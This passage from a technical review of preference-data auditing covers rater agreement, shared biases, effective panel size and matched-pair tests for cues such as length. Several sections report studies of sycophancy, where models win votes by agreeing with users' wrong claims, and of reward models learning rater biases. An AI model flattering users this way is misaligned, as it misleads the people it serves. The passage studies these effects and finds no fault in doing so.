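Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Afrin and Shihab use "shared variance" to mean variance from errors that all judges share and that differ from one response to another, as when every judge scores long answers too high. The shared variance appears only in the first formula, so even perfect agreement is not evidence that it is small.

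Two invented panels of nine judges show how far apart disagreement and error can be.

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Variance of average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Panel B | 0.04 | 4.00 | 3.56 | 0.48 |

The judges in panel B disagree sixteen times as much as those in panel A, yet the variance of their average error is less than half as large. Enlarging panel A to 900 judges would only reduce the variance of its average error to 1.00.

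A common way to save money is to buy extra labels only for pairs on which a panel disagrees. This spends the money on individual errors rather than shared ones. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study of reward models in which choosing comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Developers often discard the pairs on which raters disagree. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one response that really is better. Eighty pairs have no misleading cue, and three independent raters each judge them correctly 75% of the time. In the other 20, the worse response has a cue that misleads each rater 85% of the time.

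All three raters agree on 44% of the ordinary pairs (0.75³ + 0.25³) and on 62% of the misleading ones (0.85³ + 0.15³). A rule that keeps only unanimous pairs therefore keeps a larger share of the misleading pairs than of the ordinary ones.

| How the label is chosen | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Share of wrong labels on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100 | 37% | 46% |
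| Majority of three | 100 | 31% | 60% |
| Unanimous three | 47 | 29% | 91% |
| Unanimous nine | 11 | 44% | almost 100% |

Moving from majority vote to unanimity among three raters reduces wrong labels slightly, from 31% to 29%, but it also changes which errors remain. Mistakes on ordinary pairs don't consistently favour any kind of response, so a reward model trained on enough of them learns little from them, whereas mistakes on misleading pairs all favour the cue and teach the model to treat it as a mark of quality. Requiring nine raters to agree makes even the overall error rate worse, because nine people seldom all get an ordinary pair right by their own judgement, while a strong cue can still mislead all nine.

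In this deliberately extreme example, the cue always marks the worse response. In real data, a long answer is often the better one, and filtering would keep those correct labels too.

Majority votes can make a shared error worse even without filtering. If each rater is independently right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p when p is below one half. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in human data with known answers. Students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students leaned towards answering "non-cancerous" and missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majorities of seven students missed more, and the miss rate rose with group size. When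 90% were cancerous, majorities instead amplified the opposite error, calling non-cancerous cells cancerous. At less extreme rates the students were still biased, but each was right more often than not, and majorities were more accurate than individuals.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

The *effective number of raters* is how many independent raters would carry the same information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For k raters whose errors correlate at ρ on average, it is

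effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With no correlation, the effective number is k. With any positive correlation, it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many raters join the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlated among nine AI judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who had labelled the same pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If they had made errors at the same rates but independently, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

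The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% if the judges had been independent. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9%. If they had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

Kohli also tested the same judges on 1,000 preference comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark with a fixed answer key. The effective number was 2.0, and this time the best single judge scored 95.5%, clearly above the majority's 92.7%. Using judges from different companies barely helped, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies. On the sentence task, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. The effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous items don't explain the result.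 The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give different figures.

A smaller study, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It used three models to decide how prediction-market questions had turned out, and their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Majority voting gained about one percentage point over a single model, compared with about nine if the errors had been independent.

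An auditor cannot work out from an average correlation how often all raters are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that this rate can differ between panels with identical error rates and identical correlations between every two members. If all models get the same 5% of questions wrong and each errs independently on 20% of the rest, a panel of three will all be wrong on 5.8% of questions. With nine models the figure is 5.0%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%.

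### Why the effective number needs known answers

Calculating the effective number of judges requires the correlation between their errors, and nobody can identify errors without an answer key. The correlation between their judgements can't replace it, because judges also agree when they are all right. Putting the 0.61 from the study of twelve peer judges into the formula would count agreement that comes from shared knowledge as shared error. The judgements alone can't separate the two, for the reasons given in the previous section.

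An imperfect answer key can bias the result in either direction. If the key shares a bias with the panel, that bias doesn't count as error, and the panel looks more independent than it is. In Kohli's comparison with people, simulated panels of ten human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the AI judges. But the key was the majority view of the same human population, so a mistake made by nearly everyone counted as the right answer, and an AI judge that avoided it would have been marked wrong. The human figure is therefore weak evidence that people share fewer biases than AI judges do.

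If the answer key has errors, the panel looks less independent than it is. Afrin and Shihab prove this for the common practice of treating one stronger judge's scores as true quality. Whenever that judge is wrong, every member of the panel appears to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose nine judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the key has errors with a variance of 0.5. The judges' errors will seem to correlate at 0.33, and an analyst will conclude that the nine votes are worth only 2.5 independent ones.

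For tasks without ground truth, an auditor can use a figure from similar tasks with checkable answers. That figure may well be too high, because raters have less need for cues on the checkable tasks.

### Repeated checks and discussion

Some quality-control systems send a label to more reviewers until confidence in the label is high enough. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what happens when the reviewers, human or AI, share a bias. In their example, an annotator prefers the longer of two responses, and two reviewers in turn confirm the choice. A system that treats the reviews as independent accepts the label, although length may have swayed both reviewers too.

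In Yang and colleagues' model, the log-odds that a reviewer supports a label are +w if the label is right and −w if it is wrong, and a bias that favours the label adds d. If w is 1 and d is 2, unbiased reviewers support a right label 73% of the time, and biased reviewers support a wrong label equally often. Someone who ignores the possibility of bias and starts at 50% confidence will typically be about 99% sure of the wrong label after ten biased reviews. Yang and colleagues prove that this confidence approaches certainty as reviews accumulate whenever d is larger than w. When d is smaller than w, the same person will eventually conclude from repeated reviews that the label is wrong.

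Their own method keeps track of both explanations. If it starts with a 50% probability that the label is correct and a 30% probability that the bias is active, the first probability levels off at 70% in this example, however many reviews come in. This reflects the uncertainty better, but the 70% comes entirely from the initial guess about the bias, which the reviews cannot correct.

Asking someone to label the pair afresh can help, but only if the bias is stronger or weaker, relative to the labeller's skill, than it is in the reviews. A new labeller who is as easily swayed by length adds nothing. In one simulation with two kinds of bias and heavy penalties for mistakes, the method accepted wrong labels in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a system that ignored bias. However, the simulation gave the method the true strength of every bias, which an auditor of human raters doesn't know.

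Discussion can also create agreement without making answers more accurate. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents answer medical exam questions separately, read a summary of all three analyses and then vote again. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the share of unanimous votes rose from 56–90% to 84–97%, depending on which of three models the agents used. The share of questions on which the agents were unanimous and wrong rose from 5–11% to 8–24%.

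Nguyen and colleagues then measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 50% means agreement is useless. This chance fell from 67–69% before the discussion to 54–57% after it. Unanimous final votes were right 81–94% of the time when the first vote was also unanimous, but only 58–63% of the time when the first vote was split two to one. Someone who saw only the final vote could not tell these cases apart.

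Discussion made agreement less informative because dissenters often gave way even when they were right. Lone dissenters switched to the majority's answer in 59–72% of cases when they had been right and in 68–78% when they had been wrong. In a simulation where only mistaken dissenters switched, agreement stayed about as informative as before. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the votes cast before discussion.

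These were AI agents, but the advice plausibly applies to people too. In some annotation projects, raters discuss each disagreement until they settle it, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes. An auditor who sees only the settled labels can't tell which ones the raters first disagreed on.

### What training does with disagreement

According to *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, the usual ways of handling disagreement share the assumption that every item has a single true label and disagreement obscures it. Some developers take the majority label and discard the rest. Others treat disagreement as a sign that an item is too hard and exclude it.

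Filtering votes before measuring agreement can greatly raise the reported figure, as NVIDIA's public datasets of human preferences show. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five votes per pair on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three votes closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.489 for the raw votes, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after all three. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar filters on more than 40,000 pairs and reported a kappa of 0.890, which they partly credit to the filtering.

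A kappa calculated after removing pairs on which raters disagreed partly reflects the filtering. Three raters tossing coins would be unanimous on a quarter of all pairs, and their kappa on those pairs would be 1. The unfiltered value of 0.489 is more informative, and readers should ask for the unfiltered value whenever a dataset's description mentions removed disagreements. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, describes a dataset from which researchers removed 15% of samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus, and reports an alpha of 0.701.

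Removing whole raters is riskier than removing pairs. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the contractor for that dataset removed annotations from people who consistently had low agreement with others, as part of a clean-up that excluded about half of all annotations. This removes careless raters, but it would also remove a careful rater who lacks a bias that everyone else has. In the example of 100 pairs, suppose one rater ignores the cue and has a 75% chance of being right on each pair. She agrees with the other raters on 57% of pairs, while they agree with one another on 65%. A filter based on agreement would therefore remove her first, even though she is right 75% of the time and the others only 63%.

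Developers also use agreement to decide how much a pair should count. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, one training method multiplies each pair's influence by the average strength of the preference, so a pair counts three times as much when raters call one response "much better" as when they call it "slightly better". Mixed votes lower that average. The reward model trained this way scored 92.7% on RewardBench, against 91.5% without the weighting. But if a cue makes raters agree on a strong preference, the weighting increases that cue's influence.

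Reward models can filter labels in place of people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using two reward models together to decide which human labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked the results, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. This is good evidence that the filter removes careless labels, but the check would not detect a bias that the checkers share with the reward models.

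The rater disagreements that get discarded are often not errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recovered the individual human votes behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Raters clearly diverged on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. The paper sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of the disagreement, allowing several causes per pair. Response length contributed to the disagreement in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample, while mistakes in the responses contributed in only 24% and 14%. In one typical pair, both responses answered a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53.

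Pairs on which raters disagree help detect a shared length bias because they show how much of the preference for longer responses is individual. If a filter removes these pairs, a preference that some raters rejected can look universal. Majority labels cause a similar problem because they don't record how each rater voted.

Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models trained on majority labels scored one response above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't fix this.

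### What low agreement does show

Low agreement is much firmer evidence of how accurate raters are than high agreement. If exactly one response in each pair is better, one of the two raters is wrong whenever they disagree. Two raters who disagree on 38% of pairs must therefore have an average error rate of at least 19%, however their errors are correlated. High agreement does not put an upper limit on their error rate, because two raters who always agree could always be wrong.

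Noisy labels also harm reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report that models trained on three earlier human datasets scored at most 60% on a set of difficult comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. A model of the same type trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets differ in more than their filtering, and GPT-4 supplied part of the answer key for that test, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

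Agreement is also evidence that an individual answer is right, as long as the raters vote without discussing the items. Kohli's nine AI judges were right on 91% of the items on which they were unanimous and on 63% of the others. An auditor with limited time to check for random errors would do well to start with the items on which the judges disagreed.

When raters disagree because they want different things, low agreement is a reason not to declare one system the best. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the differences between the tested AI systems looked highly significant when compared with residual noise. They were not significant (p = 0.76) when compared with how much the three annotators varied in which systems they liked, so the apparent ranking depended on who had done the rating.

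Asking raters the same question twice can help show whether a low kappa comes from carelessness or from differences in taste. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs a second time after three days and chose the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. People who repeat only about two thirds of their own choices can't be expected to agree much more often with one another. If raters reliably repeat their own choices but still disagree with each other, the disagreement is probably about taste or standards. This test doesn't reveal shared bias, because a rater who consistently prefers longer responses would also repeat her choices.

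## Finding the features that may be swaying raters

An auditor has to name a cue before testing whether it biases raters. For example, the equation of Ferrara and colleagues has a term for one cue that someone has already specified. To find candidates, researchers have checked raters' choices against features they already suspected, used software to propose features, and compared responses of equal rated quality to see what else predicts the choice. These methods find correlations between features and votes, but a correlation may exist because the feature makes responses better.

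### Starting from a list of suspects

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human votes reward *sycophancy*, meaning that a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between responses. For each pair, GPT-4 judged 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's stated beliefs. Each judgement became a number φ, equal to +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. They then fitted

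log-odds that raters prefer A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score gap written as a weighted sum over named features. Each weight α estimates how much one feature affects raters' preferences when the other features are equal.

The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, or 0.24 in log-odds. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

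Such weights are hard to interpret when features tend to occur together. GPT-4 had separately judged agreement with the user's stated beliefs and with their implied beliefs, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell from the data how much each contributed, so they reported one combined effect. They also refitted the model leaving out one feature at a time. The broad pattern remained, but this only tests the effect of omitting features on the list, and a feature that nobody thought of could matter more.

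The 2023 regression did not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid and grade each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on anonymous answers to their own prompts, and with Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

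| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement far more when a factual claim was right than when a moral claim was wrong, so part of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found was probably justified. Arena visitors favoured agreement more when a moral claim was wrong than when a factual claim was right, which looks much more like bias. However, an AI model labelled which moral claims were wrong, and the visitors might disagree with its labels.

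Raters may also treat different parts of sycophancy differently. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice, mostly from PRISM. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) included an AI judge's accuracy score and 13 style features in a regression on about 115,000 Arena votes. Accuracy mattered most, but style still affected choices, and users differed widely in their taste for length and tables. The accuracy score is an imperfect control, since a second AI judge's scores fell in the same band (low, middle or high) as the first's for about 81% of responses.

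A trained model's behaviour may not show which cues sway raters, because that behaviour can have other sources. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy scores in three families of open models had reached at least 92% of their later level before preference training began.

### Software that proposes features

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) uses a language model to list the features that may be swaying raters. Given a pair of responses and the raters' choice, the model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and uses a language model to judge which response each principle favours in every pair. Principles that match the raters' choices more often than they contradict them go into a short "constitution".

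A language model could reproduce people's choices from its own preferences, without using the constitution. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human comparisons called AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels when it picked the better response without a constitution, and with 66% when it followed one derived from 65 other reversed pairs. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The constitutions therefore contain information about the votes. On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one.

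To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and retested them on more than 13,000 comparisons. Retesting matters because a few of 400 candidates will fit the first sample by luck. For each principle, the table shows how often people chose the response it favoured, among the pairs to which it applied.

| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
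|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| is more concise and structured | 47.4% | 42.9% | 42.7% |
| provides a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 50.0% | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| is overly general and vague | 30.4% | 26.8% | 26.1% |

The wording of a principle can make a finding sound worse than it is. The language model applied "overly lengthy" to 97% of Arena pairs, but surely not all of those contained an answer that was too long. The percentages in the first two rows also add up to almost exactly 100 in each dataset. The model probably picked the longer response for one principle and the shorter for the other. If so, the Arena result means that visitors chose the longer answer 57% of the time, a tilt of 0.29, and not that they liked excessive length.

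In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues find features before looking at any votes. They convert each response in a pair into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. That limit pushes each feature towards a single recognisable contrast, such as one response using emojis and the other not. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. The researchers drop descriptions that fail to predict where the feature occurs in other pairs. Finally, they regress the votes on each feature, holding the difference in word count fixed.

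They applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows how much a response's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
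| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

To measure how much the features explain, Movva and colleagues calculated how often a prediction ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from the features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. The researchers calculated that the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In 60.4% of 5,000 Community Alignment pairs, the rater's written explanation also matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

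In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%). Whether those votes were biased still depends on the standard used to judge them, since the visitors presumably got what they wanted.

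The sustainability result suggests that a strong correlation may not reflect a bias. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves at the centre or on the left politically, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. The raters may have been right every time, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even where a user needs it.

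Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make raters more likely to prefer a response on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A preference that nearly all raters in one dataset share may therefore be specific to those raters, though differences in the prompts and responses could also explain it.

### Holding rated quality fixed

Another way to find a cue is to compare responses that raters consider equally good in one respect and see what still predicts their preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, did this for *typicality*, the tendency of a text to be familiar and predictable. Psychologists have found that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe what is easy to read. To measure typicality, the researchers used a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, and calculated how probable it found each response.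 Their equation is

reward = true quality + α × log-probability under the base model + noise

A positive α means that raters reward typical text beyond its quality.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The only predictor was the difference in average log-probability per *token* (a word or piece of a word) under a base model. Its estimated coefficient, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An α of 0.57 means that a response whose tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other's is predicted to get the higher helpfulness rating 64% of the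 time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

Other datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so the researchers could only count how often the preferred response was also the more typical one. In two datasets with human ratings, this happened 51.6% to 60.8% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. They also found the pattern in UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 supplied those labels, so they aren't evidence about human raters.

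The HelpSteer result is solid evidence that typical text gets higher helpfulness ratings, but weaker evidence of bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation and relevance. Clear writing is probably also more predictable, and if so, part of α reflects better writing rather than bias. The regression also didn't adjust for length. But if statements seem truer when they are easy to read, raters will have overrated the correctness of typical responses. The typical response in a matched pair would then often be the less correct one, and α would understate the bias.

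Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a positive α to explain why chat models often tell the same few jokes. When many answers are about equally good, even a slight preference for typical answers determines which one training favours.

### How length can mislead in both directions

Suppose raters have no length bias. In half of the long-versus-short pairs, the longer answer adds a useful point worth 1.2 in log-odds, and in the rest it adds only padding. Raters would prefer the longer answer in 77% of the pairs where it adds a useful point and 50% of the others, or 63% overall. A regression on length alone would show a log-odds advantage of 0.55 for longer answers, all of it due to the useful points.

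The auditor might try to fix this by asking an AI model which longer answers add something useful. If the model is right three times out of four, a quarter of the answers it marks as padding are actually useful. The longer answer then wins 57% of the pairs marked as padding, which leaves an apparent bias of 0.27 where none exists. Imperfect measures of quality routinely leave some apparent bias like this, and they include the accuracy and correctness scores in the studies above.

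A control can also hide a real bias. Suppose the extra words are always padding and raters favour them by 0.5. If the AI model shares this bias and always marks the longer answer as more informative, the regression can't distinguish length from informativeness and may attribute the raters' preference to informativeness. Sharma and colleagues' list included "informative" and "rigorous", both judged by GPT-4, so their analysis could have this problem.

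Finally, raters can be biased towards a feature that doesn't correlate with their votes. If long answers are worse by 0.4 on average because they ramble, and raters favour length by 0.4, the longer answer wins half the time. The near-even split on length in AlpacaEval therefore doesn't show that those raters are unbiased. To learn whether length itself affects votes, an auditor has to change the length of a response and as little else as possible, as the next section describes.

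### What discovery misses

If every response in a dataset opens by praising the user's question, or if none does, the votes contain no information about whether raters like praise. Movva and colleagues found large differences in what datasets can measure. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The responses in Community Alignment came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content. A developer can check for such gaps without votes, before paying raters. They matter because a reward model will still score responses with the missing feature, and the policy may start producing them.

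Automatic tools can also miss rare cues. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Tools can also miss cues that they have no way to describe. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automatic search of RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons, that found length and formatting without being prompted to look for them. In one part of the benchmark, however, none of 95 candidate features was significant, and the search couldn't show whether this was because no cues were present or because it lacked the vocabulary to describe them. Findeis and colleagues warn that a dataset may contain harmful biases even if the constitution generated from it doesn't.

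Some discovery tools start from known mistakes, which makes them unsuitable for finding a bias that all raters share. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in reward models and keeps a candidate only if the reward model's choice differed from the human vote. If a reward model has learned the raters' bias, its choices match their votes, so the tool would discard the evidence of that bias. *BiasScope* (2026) has a language model study the explanations that AI judges give for their wrong verdicts, which requires knowing which verdicts were wrong.

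Asking people for reasons can miss a cue that sways raters without their noticing. For *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people looked at Arena pairs and said why someone else had preferred the winning response. They chose "other reason(s)" instead of one of 21 listed categories only 8.35% of the time. The paper concludes that the categories cover more than 90% of human preferences, but the result shows only that they cover most of the explanations people find plausible.

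The hardest errors to find are omissions that no rater noticed. Suppose that one summary of a drug trial leaves out a serious side effect, the other includes it, and the raters haven't read the trial report. The omission doesn't affect their votes, so a regression gives the side effect a weight of zero, just as it would if raters had considered it and found it unimportant. Software that looks for features that explain the votes would have no basis for proposing it either. Someone has to know beforehand what a good response should contain, which for the drug trial means reading the report. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could count silence about a user's false claim as a form of sycophancy because their grader assessed the claim separately from the response.

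## Testing a suspected bias with matched pairs

An auditor who suspects that length sways raters can rewrite a response so that only its length changes and ask raters to choose between the two versions. Analysing ordinary votes can't replace this experiment. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from compar:IA, a French site where people compare chatbots, and found that the more formatting a chatbot used, the more its rating fell after adjusting for formatting (correlation −0.98). Users may have liked headings and lists for their own sake, or the stronger chatbots may have organised their answers better because the answers themselves were better. The votes fit both explanations, and the paper concludes that separating them takes an experiment that varies presentation and keeps content fixed.

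### How the test works

A *matched pair* is two responses that differ in one cue and, as far as possible, nothing else. The auditor first names the cue and the stand-in standard. A person or a language model then rewrites ordinary responses to add or remove the cue, and someone other than the raters checks that the rewrite didn't change the facts. Raters see the two versions in random order and pick the better one, and the reward model scores the same two texts. The raters' tilt is the share of votes for the version with the cue, converted to log-odds.

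In a perfect matched pair, the quality gap between the responses is just whatever the cue itself is worth, so

tilt = value of the cue + shared bias

Matched pairs control for everything that tends to accompany the cue, such as the extra useful points in many long answers. They don't control for the value of the cue itself, so the standard must include an upper limit on that value. For example, under rating instructions that favour brevity, the value of padding is at most zero.

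A small tilt takes many votes to detect. Auditors usually want a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no tilt and detects a real one 80% of the time. If the true share of votes for the cue is p, the number of independent judgements needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True share choosing the cue | Tilt | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
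| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 85 |

Votes on the same pair are not independent, since one clumsy rewrite affects all of them. If three votes on a pair correlate at 0.3, they provide as much information as about 1.9 independent votes. At that correlation, distinguishing a 55% preference rate from 50% takes about 420 pairs, or 1,250 votes.

Raters who see two nearly identical texts side by side will probably notice the difference, and may react to it more strongly than they would in ordinary work. An auditor can hide the difference by showing the two versions to different raters, each next to the same third response, and comparing how often each version wins. Detecting a difference between 55% and 50% this way takes about 3,100 judgements, four times as many as the side-by-side test needs.

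### When a rewrite changes more than the cue

Language models usually do the rewriting, and they tend to change more than the feature being tested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* using film reviews that did or did not start with a vowel, a difference that should not matter to a reward model. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to switch whether it did. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so a simple comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

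Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time to restore the cue, then compare the two rewritten versions. Neither version has typos, and in this example both score −5.6, which correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewriting moved further from zero as typos increased. In real reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did, and they suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

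Double rewriting gives the right answer under two assumptions. Side effects must be equally likely when the model adds the cue and when it removes it, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the cue is present. Changing an answer's length can easily violate the first assumption. The model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one, so the longer version would have more facts whichever rewrite came first.

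Side effects can also build up from one rewrite to the next. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase or simplify scientific and medical sentences, and used an AI judge to detect changes in how certain the sentences sounded. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In radiology reports, Claude 4.5 Haiku raised it in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. In scientific text, though, most of the change came with the first rewrite.

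If an auditor always starts from responses without the cue, the model always rewrites the version without the cue twice. Any extra confidence from the second rewrite then favors the version without the cue. Starting half the pairs from responses with the cue and half from responses without it would cancel this effect, if the second rewrite adds the same amount of confidence to both kinds.

The rewriting model's style can also sway people. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved over the human originals, especially for clarity and excitement. If a test compares originals with rewrites, the measured effect of the cue would include some of that preference.

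A control group of harmless paraphrases can show how much of an effect comes from rewriting alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer to 14.1%. They also re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical recommendations, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with paraphrases. The method did confirm a gender bias in how models guess people's occupations from biographies.

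The same control works for preference comparisons. Suppose raters choose a more confident rewrite over the original 60% of the time, and a neutral paraphrase by the same model over the original 57% of the time. The log-odds are 0.405 and 0.282, so confidence accounts for a difference of only about 0.12, which by itself would lead raters to choose the more confident version about 53% of the time.

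Another useful check is to edit in both directions. *RewardExplainer* adds a suspected cue to the lower-scoring response of a pair and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and accepts the cue only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. No more than 48% of the proposed cues passed in any of its tests, so a plausible explanation of a score is often wrong.

### Five cues tested on people and reward models

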